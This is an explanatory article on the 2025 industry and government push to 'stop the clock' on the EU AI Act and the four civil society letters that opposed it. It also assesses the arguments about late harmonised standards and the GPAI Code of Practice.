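# Civil society letters against a "stop the clock" pause of the EU AI Act, 2025

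## What was the proposed AI Act pause, and who asked for it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages over the following three years. In June and July 2025, with most of those stages still ahead, trade associations, startup founders, the heads of large European companies and several governments asked the EU to "stop the clock" by passing legislation to postpone some or all of them. Some also wanted to reopen the law, which means amending its content and not just its dates. On 9 July 2025, according to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), 52 experts, academics and organisations, including the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), wrote to the European Commission to oppose any delay or reopening.

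### The law and its timetable

The Act grades its rules by the harm an AI system could do. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists banned practices including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems are legal but carry the strictest duties short of a ban. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use named in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants' CVs or scoring people's creditworthiness. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, for example in robot-assisted surgery. The Commission's reason for regulating such systems is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits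 office has treated someone unfairly.

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many different tasks. The AI Act covers them in a separate chapter, which places duties on the company that provides the model.

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose changes to the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet, then have to adopt them. The Commission proposed the Act itself in April 2021, and European Sources Online dates Parliament's formal endorsement to 13 March 2024 and the Council's to 21 May 2024. For a pause, the Commission could propose new dates, but Parliament and the Council would have to agree to them before the old ones arrived.

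The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the rules for GPAI models, while national competent authorities enforce most of the rest. Each member state had to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025, and in June some had not yet chosen a lead body.

Article 113 of the AI Act sets its timetable. Parliament and the Council adopted the following version in 2024, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*.

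| Date | What was to start |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty to ensure AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models; rules on governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex III; the Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

The GPAI duties bound providers from August 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the AI Office could enforce them only from August 2026 for new models, and from August 2027 for models already on the market. A company that released a model in the autumn of 2025 therefore had legal duties, but the AI Office could not fine it for neglecting them until the following August.

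### The missing standards and the late Code

Those calling for a delay argued that it was needed because two sets of documents the Act relies on were not yet final.

Harmonised standards turn the Act's legal requirements into technical specifications that engineers can build and test against. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, to write them for ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, Article 40 of the Act gives systems built to that standard a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, who must then show that the system does not comply. Without a standard, a provider can still sell a high-risk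 system, but it has to work out for itself what compliance means and defend that reading if an authority challenges it.

Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, reported in April that the standards bodies would finish the standards, due in August 2025, only in 2026. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson on digital matters, replied that the standards "are not mandatory", conceded that they would make compliance much easier, and raised the possibility of temporary substitutes. After the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission still has to check it against the Act before the Official Journal can refer to it. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to start in August 2026, so even a standard that appeared early that year would have left companies a few months to use it.

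For GPAI models, the equivalent document was the Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers may sign it or show compliance another way. According to the Commission's FAQ, it does not carry the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards do. The Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the Code, according to *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply. Companies therefore had neither document throughout June, but they and their critics disagreed about whether that justified changing the law's dates.

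### How the demand grew

The proposal entered the Council's papers through Poland, which held the rotating presidency in the first half of 2025 and had made simpler digital rules a priority. The Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), a presidency paper dated 2 June, collects suggestions from stakeholders, including one to reuse the "stop-the-clock" mechanism from an earlier package that postponed companies' sustainability duties. Compliance deadlines in technology laws, such as the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, would move if compliance tools such as standards were not available. The presidency offered these ideas "for further analysis", not as a position of the member states. The suggestions also leaned towards business. The paper lists thirteen bodies thatTook part in the presidency's April roundtable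 alongside Commission officials, and all were industry associations or alliances.

When telecommunications ministers met in Luxembourg on 6 June, Dariusz Standerski of Poland's digital ministry promoted the mechanism in person. Other governments wanted different things. The Czech deputy minister, Jan Kavalírek, proposed a further two years for parts of the Act that did not yet apply, heise online's *AI Regulation* reports. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open" to reviewing longer deadlines because the standards were late, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025). Denmark's minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called for a moratorium on new digital rules in general. Spain's Óscar López supported simplification but resisted the slogan, saying "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks", as quoted in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters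 still unclear* from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, gave the most important answer. She told the ministers that if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...". She also complained that the debate was making companies less willing to engage with the rules. In the same weeks, she said the Commission's simplification plans would cut red tape and reporting duties, and that it did not plan to change the main structure of its legislation.

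A few days later, Standerski explained the Polish idea to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He wanted a delay only if the compliance tools were missing, and he warned against an unconditional pause. He admitted that the timing was a problem for GPAI models, because their rules would start to apply in August and the Commission planned to propose its simplification law only in the last quarter of the year. He suggested an informal understanding that the Commission would not take member states to court for failing to implement the rules in the meantime. Bertuzzi reported that discussions of a delay within the Commission had so far concerned only the high-risk requirements.

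By late June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for the EU to freeze its plans to enforce the Act. On 26 June, as EU leaders met in Brussels, CCIA Europe urged them to tell the Commission to change its timetable. CCIA Europe is the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple. Its press release, *AI Act* (2025), asks for a pause for as long as the necessary standards "remain unavailable or delayed" and names no end date. CCIA Europe warned that a rushed start would put at risk the €3.4 trillion that it said the Commission expected AI to add to the EU economy by 2030, but did not estimate how much of that sum the Act might cost.

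Smaller companies followed on 30 June. Johannes Schildt, the founder of the Swedish healthcare company Kry, had begun drafting a letter the week before, and told reporters that Kristersson's stand had inspired him. According to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), he gathered close to 30 backers, including Anton Osika of the software company Lovable, the investor Harry Stebbings and Steffen Tjerrild of the AI video company Synthesia. They asked for a pause until the law was clear, and pointed to the unfinished Code of Practice. Julia Elf, who founded a newer company with Schildt, also argued that the burden would fall on startups and leave the market more concentrated, because large firms can pay for lawyers and compliance staff.

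### The chief executives' letter

The best-known appeal, "Stop the Clock", appeared on 3 July. It came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst and launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris earlier that year. The signatories addressed it to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Stéphane Séjourné, and Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis.

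The chief executives asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations started. It would have moved the GPAI duties, then a month away, to August 2027, and the high-risk rules from August 2026 to August 2028. Their letter said the extra time would let companies implement the rules reasonably and allow "further simplification of the new rules". The second purpose distinguishes their request from the Polish paper, which proposed stopping the clock only if standards or similar tools were missing. The chief executives wanted a fixed pause whatever the state of the standards, during which the EU would rework the obligations for both GPAI models and high-risk systems.

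The signatories did not present themselves as opponents of regulation. They praised Europe's record of balancing regulation with innovation, listed "regulatory guardrails" among its advantages, and wrote that AI "must, of course, be subject to simplified and practical regulation". They complained about "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU rules. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons, accepted this account and read the letter as a plea for legal certainty. That reading fits the passages about missing guidance better than it fits the request for simplification, which would have changed the rules as well as clarifying them.

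The signatories came from well beyond the technology sector. Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, TotalEnergies, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and the sugar producer Südzucker signed, as did ASML, which makes machines for producing computer chips. For most of these firms, the Act matters mainly because of the AI they buy or build into products. Mistral and Black Forest Labs develop AI models themselves, so the GPAI chapter directly concerned them. Several associations also signed, including the German AI Association and the German Startup Association. Some early reports named Siemens, but the company on the list is Siemens Energy.

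The number of signatories varies with the date and the method of counting. The Financial Times reported 44 companies, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025). heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counts 46 "companies, forums and associations", Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act* counts 49 business leaders, and Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) counts 50. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*, published that July, also lists 50 names, of which 46 are companies and four are associations or initiatives. The list on the initiative's website has since grown to 58. The eight additions include the photo-editing company Photoroom, the Dutch Startup Association and ASD, which represents Europe's aerospace and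 defence industries.

### The Commission's answer of 4 July

The Commission replied the next day. A journalist at its midday briefing asked when it would decide on a pause, and Regnier said, "There is no stop the clock." He also ruled out a grace period. According to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he gave the legal reason that Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into the Act and the Commission's job was to enforce it. News outlets reported the refusal widely, and it settled the matter for GPAI models because no new law could have passed before 2 August.

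The briefing was less conclusive about the high-risk rules. In an interview with Politico that week, Virkkunen had said she would decide by the end of August whether to delay them, depending on the standards. Another journalist at the briefing reminded Regnier of this, and of Virkkunen's view that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. The journalist added that the standards were not expected until the summer of 2026. A year from then would end after the rules were due to start in August 2026. Regnier replied that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready" and did not retract Virkkunen's comments.

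He also said the Commission was willing to discuss when signatories would have to start following the Code of Practice, with the end of 2025 under consideration, and that it planned to simplify digital rules later in the year through an "omnibus", a single law amending several others. Reuters' *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* (2025) gave lighter reporting duties for small companies as an example of what the omnibus might contain. Another Commission spokesperson, cited by IAPP, said of the same package that "all options remain open". Regnier had based his argument on the deadlines in the existing text, but an omnibus could change that text. One did so in 2026, moving the start of the Annex III rules to 2 December 2027.

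## What did the civil society letters of 2025 say, and who signed them?

The first of the year's four main civil society letters came out on 25 June, nine days before Regnier ruled out a pause on 4 July. Its signatories wanted to protect the Code of Practice and were not yet concerned with the Act's dates. The other three letters came from a coalition around EDRi. The coalition first defended the AI Act's timetable, and by November it was defending most of the EU's digital laws.

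| Date in 2025 | Addressees | Signatories | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Commission President von der Leyen | More than 40 academics and organisations | Resist pressure to weaken the Code of Practice |
| 9 July | Virkkunen, Séjourné and Dombrovskis | 43 organisations and 9 individuals | Neither delay nor reopen the AI Act |
| 23 September | Virkkunen; EU heads of state and government | 31 organisations | Set up the national authorities and pass the national laws the Act needs |
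| 13 November | European Commission | 127 organisations, later 133 | Halt the Digital Omnibus |

### 25 June: defending the Code of Practice

Civil society groups had been unhappy with the Code since the spring. In the third draft, the experts writing it moved several risks into an appendix of voluntary measures. The risks included child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent and risks to fundamental rights. In March, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Virkkunen, objected that such a Code would fall short of the Act's aims for GPAI models.

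By June they also worried that companies would get the final text weakened again. Lobbyists were making a last push to weaken or derail the Code, according to *AI Experts urge Von der Leyen to Resist Attacks on GPAI Code*, from the Dutch organisation ALLAI. Catelijne Muller, ALLAI's president, co-signed the letter to von der Leyen. So did the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, both Nobel laureates, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Muller rejected the idea that rules stifle innovation, and compared a company that complains about them to a carmaker that cannot build a car with brakes.

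The signatories mainly argued that the largest developers were becoming less careful as their models became more capable. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn* quotes them as writing that those companies had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing". CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is an advocacy group that took part in drafting the Code and signed the letter, and Russell sits on its board. The signatories also argued that weaker rules for model providers would shift the burden of compliance to startups and other small firms, presumably because a firm that builds a product on someone else's model has to do any checks the provider has not done. Julia Elf had cited the same small firms as a reason to pause the Act.

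They made three requests, which CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* sets out:

- Independent outside testing should be compulsory for GPAI models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models.
- The Code should have a procedure for regular updates, and a faster one for emergencies.
- The AI Office should grow to 200 staff, with 100 in its AI safety unit, about the scale of the team that supervises online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

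The signatories considered this a small demand on industry. They estimated that most of the Code's obligations would fall on five to fifteen companies and overlapped with what those companies already did.

CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, adds that the coalition criticised the March draft for making assessments of fundamental rights optional. CAIDP presents that criticism as its own, not as part of the letter, and is the more reliable source because it signed the letter. All three requests concern what the GPAI rules should contain and who should enforce them.

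### 9 July: no delay and no reopening

EDRi, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), CDT Europe and BEUC drafted the central letter, according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). EDRi is a network of NGOs, experts, advocates and academics that has worked on digital rights in Europe for more than two decades, according to its *Who we are*. ECNL specialises in laws that affect civil society organisations and works in more than 28 countries, according to Just Peace The Hague's *European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL)*. CDT Europe (2025) describes itself as a non-profit that promotes democracy and human rights in European technology law, and belongs to the same group as the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington. BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, represents national consumer groups in Brussels.

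The 43 organisations that signed included digital-rights groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, as well as Amnesty International, the European Disability Forum, the European Public Service Union and ANEC, which represents consumers when technical standards are written. The nine individuals were mostly legal scholars, among them Mireille Hildebrandt of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham. Hinton, Acemoglu, Russell, Muller and CAIDP are not on the list. The letter went to Virkkunen, Séjourné and Dombrovskis, who had all received the chief executives' letter six days earlier.

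EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) opposed a pause even though the Commission had publicly refused one five days before. The signatories did not discuss Regnier's refusal, and they mentioned the companies only as "parts of industry". They were concerned about three other things, which explains the timing.

One was the Council, where they saw "growing pressure" for a stop-the-clock mechanism. They cited the ministers' meeting of 6 June, where Poland had presented its paper, and a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 24 June. Another was the coming omnibus, which "reportedly could include revisiting" the AI Act. The third was a Politico report that the Commission was open to "targeted changes" to the Act. The omnibus, due in November, might reopen parts of the AI Act and of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR),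 the EU's main privacy law, Stieffatre noted in *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* for Agence Europe, a news service that covers the EU institutions.

The signatories said they welcomed efforts to make the EU's digital laws clearer and more coherent, but they objected even to targeted changes because they thought that once the Commission reopened a law, the amendments could go "far beyond the initial objectives". They based this on the Commission's first omnibus of 2025, which covered companies' sustainability duties. It was presented as a simplification, but the signatories thought it had "significantly diluted" those laws. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had opened an inquiry into how the Commission prepared it. The signatories saw a similar danger in proposals to reopen the GDPR.

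They then made four demands of the Commission:

- Put the full implementation and proper enforcement of the AI Act first, "instead of re-opening or delaying its implementation".
- Give up what they called a deregulation agenda, for the AI Act and for the EU's other digital laws.
- Base any proposal on evidence and necessity, with a comprehensive impact assessment and an inclusive public consultation.
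- Have the AI Office strengthen the Act's governance bodies, and set up the Advisory Forum in particular.

The third demand is a fallback. The signatories opposed any reopening, but if the Commission went ahead anyway, they wanted it to first show that the changes were needed and consult the public on them.

Article 67 of the Act requires an Advisory Forum, through which civil society and other outside groups are meant to advise on how the law is applied, but the forum did not yet exist. More than 30 civil society organisations had sent the AI Office recommendations for it in July 2024, and the signatories complained that the office had still not acted on them. (Many of the same groups wrote about the forum again the following year, in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.) The forum's absence mattered more to the signatories because they thought companies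 had too much influence over the existing channels. Corporate Europe Observatory, a signatory that monitors lobbying, had filed a complaint with the Ombudsman in June over an alleged conflict of interest in the AI Office's work on the Code. The Commission had also withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to help people harmed by AI systems claim compensation.

The signatories also held industry mainly responsible for the late standards, so they found it "especially regrettable" that companies now cited the lateness as a reason to stop the clock. The most practical argument for a delay was that the high-risk rules might start before the standards were ready. The signatories did not say what a company should do in that case, and their only answer was better implementation. When the letter came out, ECNL's Karolina Iwanska defended the existing text on different grounds, saying that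 the Act's strict duties already apply only to systems that can "profoundly impact people's rights" if nobody checks them.

The Commission does not appear to have published a reply to this letter or the other three. The closest thing to one is a comment Regnier gave Euronews for its report on the July letter, Kroet's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (2025). The comment was about the timing of the Code of Practice, as at the 4 July briefing, and not about the omnibus, the subject of the letter.

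### 23 September: the missing national authorities

The next letter responded to a missed deadline. Member states had to designate national authorities by 2 August, and according to the signatories "almost no Member State" had done so. The signatories also knew that governments were about to give their opinions in the AI Board, where member states' representatives coordinate how they apply the Act, on a pause. The Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works, one of the 31 signatories, hosts the full text under the title *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*.

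In July the coalition had treated the pause as something companies and some ministers wanted from the EU. In September it described a "vicious cycle" between the EU and national governments. The signatories argued that governments hesitated to pass laws and hire staff because they feared the work would be wasted if the EU delayed or amended the Act, and that their lateness then became another argument for delaying it. The signatories blamed both sides. They accused the Commission of becoming "a roadblock" to national implementation and criticised it for not responding to biometric surveillance in Hungary, which they saw as a test of whether it would defend the Act's bans.

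They listed several consequences. People who believed an AI system had violated their rights had no working authority to complain to. Where a country had not passed a law on penalties, nobody could fine a company for breaking the Act. Some high-risk systems also need a certificate from an independent assessor before they go on sale, but a country without a "notifying authority" cannot approve the assessors. On this last point the signatories cited *Let the Clock Run*, a statement by the TIC Council, the trade association of the testing and certification industry. The council's members stood to earn money from those assessments, but the statement shows that business was not united behind a pause.

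The signatories also gave the GPAI duties as an example of rules that nobody could enforce without national authorities. This example is weak because the AI Office is responsible for enforcing those duties, and its powers had not yet begun. The bans are a much better example, since national authorities do most of the enforcement and the rules on penalties had started to apply in August.

The signatories asked the Commission to keep its commitment to implementing the Act on time, "without delaying or reopening" it, and to use its oversight powers to press member states to pass their laws and to designate and fund their authorities. They asked member states to pass the implementing legislation before the end of the year and to make sure the new authorities had enough resources and involved civil society in their work. On the standards, they said the Commission should take "alternative measures"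 to keep the Act on schedule instead of letting industry set the agenda. That goes further than the July letter, although they did not say which measures they meant.

This letter had fewer signatories: 31 organisations, 22 of which had also signed in July. The other nine were mostly national groups, such as Homo Digitalis in Greece and D3 in Portugal, which suits a letter aimed at national governments. BEUC and Amnesty International did not sign, nor did any individuals.

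### 13 November: the whole Digital Omnibus

The final letter came after a draft of the omnibus leaked. Agence Europe analysed the draft on 6 November, two weeks before the Commission was due to publish the omnibus. *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025), a press release from the European Network Against Racism (ENAR), dates the joint letter to 13 November and counts 127 signatories. Agence Europe's *Digital Omnibus* dates its publication to 11 November. The version now on EDRi's website, *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, has 133 signatories. The later additions include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group.

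The signatories said the plans could be "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Most of their letter concerns privacy. They expected the Commission to weaken the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules, which limit how companies and governments can track people through their phones and other devices. They mentioned the AI Act in two short paragraphs. In the first, they warned in general terms that the omnibus would remove some of the Act's safeguards and delay others, such as penalties for selling dangerous AI systems.

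In the second paragraph, the signatories wrote that the existing Act would require anyone developing AI tools that could affect important decisions, such as whether a person receives benefits, to register in a public database. Under the leaked plan, providers could "unilaterally and secretly exempt themselves from all obligations", and neither the public nor the authorities would know.

CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*, about a later letter on this point alone, explains that Article 6(3) already allows the provider of a system listed in Annex III to decide that the system is not high-risk. Article 49(2) requires a provider that does this to register the system anyway. Under the original Act, a company that sells software for sorting job applications could therefore exempt itself from the high-risk duties, but it would have to list the software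 publicly, where a journalist or a rejected applicant could find the entry and question it. The proposed amendment would have deleted Article 49(2). The signatories were right that exemptions would become harder to see, but their wording suggests that the omnibus would create the power to self-exempt, which the Act already contained.

They ended with three demands. The Commission should immediately halt any attempt to reopen the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules, the AI Act or other core digital protections. It should reaffirm its commitment to rights-based digital rules and enforce the existing ones. It should also protect the EU's democratic process and give civil society and affected communities a meaningful part in it. The demands no longer included the impact assessment requested in July. With a draft already circulating, the coalition was trying to stop the proposal altogether.

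The demand about process came from a complaint that the Commission's procedures were "rushed and opaque". EDRi's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025) went further, saying that the Commission had never put the proposals to a transparent consultation. The same page mentions that EDRi had answered a Commission call for evidence on the omnibus that autumn. The Commission had therefore asked for views on the package in general, so EDRi's complaint holds only for the specific changes that were leaked.

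The signatories' alternative for companies that found the laws hard to follow was more guidance and better tools. The Commission was already offering something similar. On the day he refused the pause, Regnier wrote on LinkedIn that the Commission was setting up a service desk to help businesses comply with the AI Act, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

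Because the letter covered so many laws, it attracted groups that had signed neither of the previous two, including the Austrian Trade Union Federation, the European Environmental Bureau, Transparency International EU, the Chaos Computer Club and noyb, a privacy organisation known for its legal complaints against large technology companies. Amnesty International returned. Of the 43 organisations that signed in July, 33 signed again. Nineteen organisations, including EDRi, ECNL and CDT Europe, signed all three of the coalition's letters.

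BEUC, the fourth drafter of the July letter, was again absent, but it wrote separately to the member states to urge them not to support the package, as Stieffatre reported in *BEUC urges Member States not to back European Commission's digital simplification package*. On 19 November 2026, a year after the Commission published its proposals, the wider coalition addressed a new appeal to EU legislators (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

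## How strong were the arguments for and against a delay?

The case for postponing the high-risk rules was much stronger than the case for postponing the GPAI rules, because companies were right that the harmonised standards would not be ready in time. The evidence only partly supports the reply in the letters that industry itself had made the standards late.

### Could companies comply without the standards?

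In October 2025, when Denmark held the Council presidency, its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said that companies lacked the right guidelines and standards, "and if they can't comply, what's the point?" She considered a pause legitimate, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

Olsen overstated the legal position, since the standards are voluntary. But the Act's own requirements are vague. Article 9, for example, allows a high-risk system on the market only if its remaining risk is "acceptable", and the Act does not say how much bias in a CV-sorting tool would be acceptable. Some opponents of a pause had made the same complaint, including Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog that later signed the July letter. Its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025) says that companies "do not actually know" what words such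 as "transparency" mean in law.

JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is writing the standards. It described its timetable to a Council working party in slides dated 23 September 2025, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025, though other accounts, including the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, give August 2025. In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to start. JTC 21 expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, which left companies almost no time to apply them.

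In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the boards wanted the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. Each draft would still go to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national standards body. If the result was positive, the members could skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. Several committee members warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS.

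By late 2026 the set of standards was still far from complete. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first one that July. It covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures for keeping its AI systems in line with the law. Companies could rely on it from 14 October, after the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists standards as still under development in July for risk management, datasets, bias, cybersecurity, human oversight and conformity assessment. JTC 21 had finished a draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's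 *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The German standards body, DIN (2026), opened its public enquiry on that draft only on 11 September 2026 and closed it two months later.

On 2 August 2026, the original start date for the Annex III rules, no harmonised standard yet gave companies a presumption of conformity. The postponement may have taken some pressure off JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards. But the committee had already pointed to late 2026 for them in its slides, two months before the Commission proposed any new dates.

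The signatories of the September letter wanted "alternative measures" instead of a delay, and the Act provides one. Article 41 lets the European Commission write "common specifications", its own technical rules, when standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning to write any at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Common specifications would have met the companies' complaint without moving any date, but the Commission would have had to write within months what JTC 21 had not finished in almost three years.

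### Who made the standards late?

The July signatories held industry mainly responsible for the delays. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, later called it "somewhat problematic, even hypocritical" to cause delays and then use them as a reason to reopen the debate. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed him about the Act and quote him in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*.

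Corporate Europe Observatory provides the most detailed evidence on who writes the standards. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so the researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as involved, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. Of the 143 people they found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%, while 23 came from academia and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The list is incomplete, since the Commission spoke of more than 200 experts. The researchers saw no reason to suspect a bias in who reported their membership, but the method may overcount consultants who sell advice on AI standards, because they have an obvious motive to advertise their membership.

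The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many members answered or whether freelance consultants counted as independents. In January 2025, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

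Both counts measure who could influence the content of the standards, not who slowed the work. The watchdog's researchers found one concrete case of delay. An expert who sat on the committee told them that large American technology companies had pushed to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as the quality management standard. Other experts objected that it deals with an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The Commission also found it unsuitable, partly because its definition of "risk" covers risk to the organisation, not to people's health, safety or rights. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

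Some interviewees suspected companies of stalling to keep decisions at the international level, where civil society groups have less access. The researchers offer no proof of this. EN 18286, the standard at the centre of the dispute, was the first that JTC 21 finished, so the dispute does not explain why the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and other topics are even later.

JTC 21 gave more ordinary reasons in its slides. The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Commission officials told the committee in November 2025 that a shortage of technical expertise was largely to blame, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The drafts also needed a lot of rework. When the Commission reviewed all of them in February 2025,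 it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. It later asked for so many improvements to the cybersecurity draft that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. The committee also had to work through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the risk management draft.

The Commission also contributed to the delay. It made its first request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal, and replaced that request only in the second quarter of 2025, around the time the first deadline expired. Some of the lost time went into including more interests in the committee, which civil society groups wanted. The signatories' accusation is therefore plausible for quality management but unproven for the standards as a whole.

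Their complaint about influence over content is better founded. National delegations vote on the drafts, while the consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations that the EU funds to take part do not. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three of the delegations. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, told the Commission that important questions about transparency remained open, including public access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership. She wrote in her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that this matters because harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. These are good reasons to open up the committee, but they have little bearing on when the high-risk rules should start.

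### Were the rules for GPAI models ready?

The startup founders who wrote on 30 June 2025 complained that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form", meaning the unfinished Code of Practice. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) replied that the rules did exist, in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and that the Code was only an optional way to follow them. Laura Caroli had advised Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in drafting the Code.

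Article 53 covers all GPAI models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. A company could start on the documentation or the copyright policy without the Code. Knowing when it had done enough to mitigate a systemic risk was much harder, so the founders had a reasonable argument about that duty.

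However, few companies face that difficulty. Caroli and Uuk note that only a handful have models with systemic risk, and many of those had already published safety frameworks under commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry practice. A startup that builds an app on another company's model usually has no duties under either article.

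The Commission published the Code hours after Caroli and Uuk's article appeared, so providers had very little time to study it before their duties began. The short notice justified patience in enforcement, which the Act's timetable already allowed for, but not the two-year delay that the chief executives requested.

### Would a pause have given companies legal certainty?

CCIA Europe (2025) argued that stopping the clock would give developers and users of AI legal certainty and a "fair compliance window". Caroli and Uuk argued that further delay would undermine legal certainty and penalise companies that had prepared early. Both appealed to legal certainty, but CCIA Europe was mainly concerned with what the rules require, and Caroli and Uuk with when they apply.

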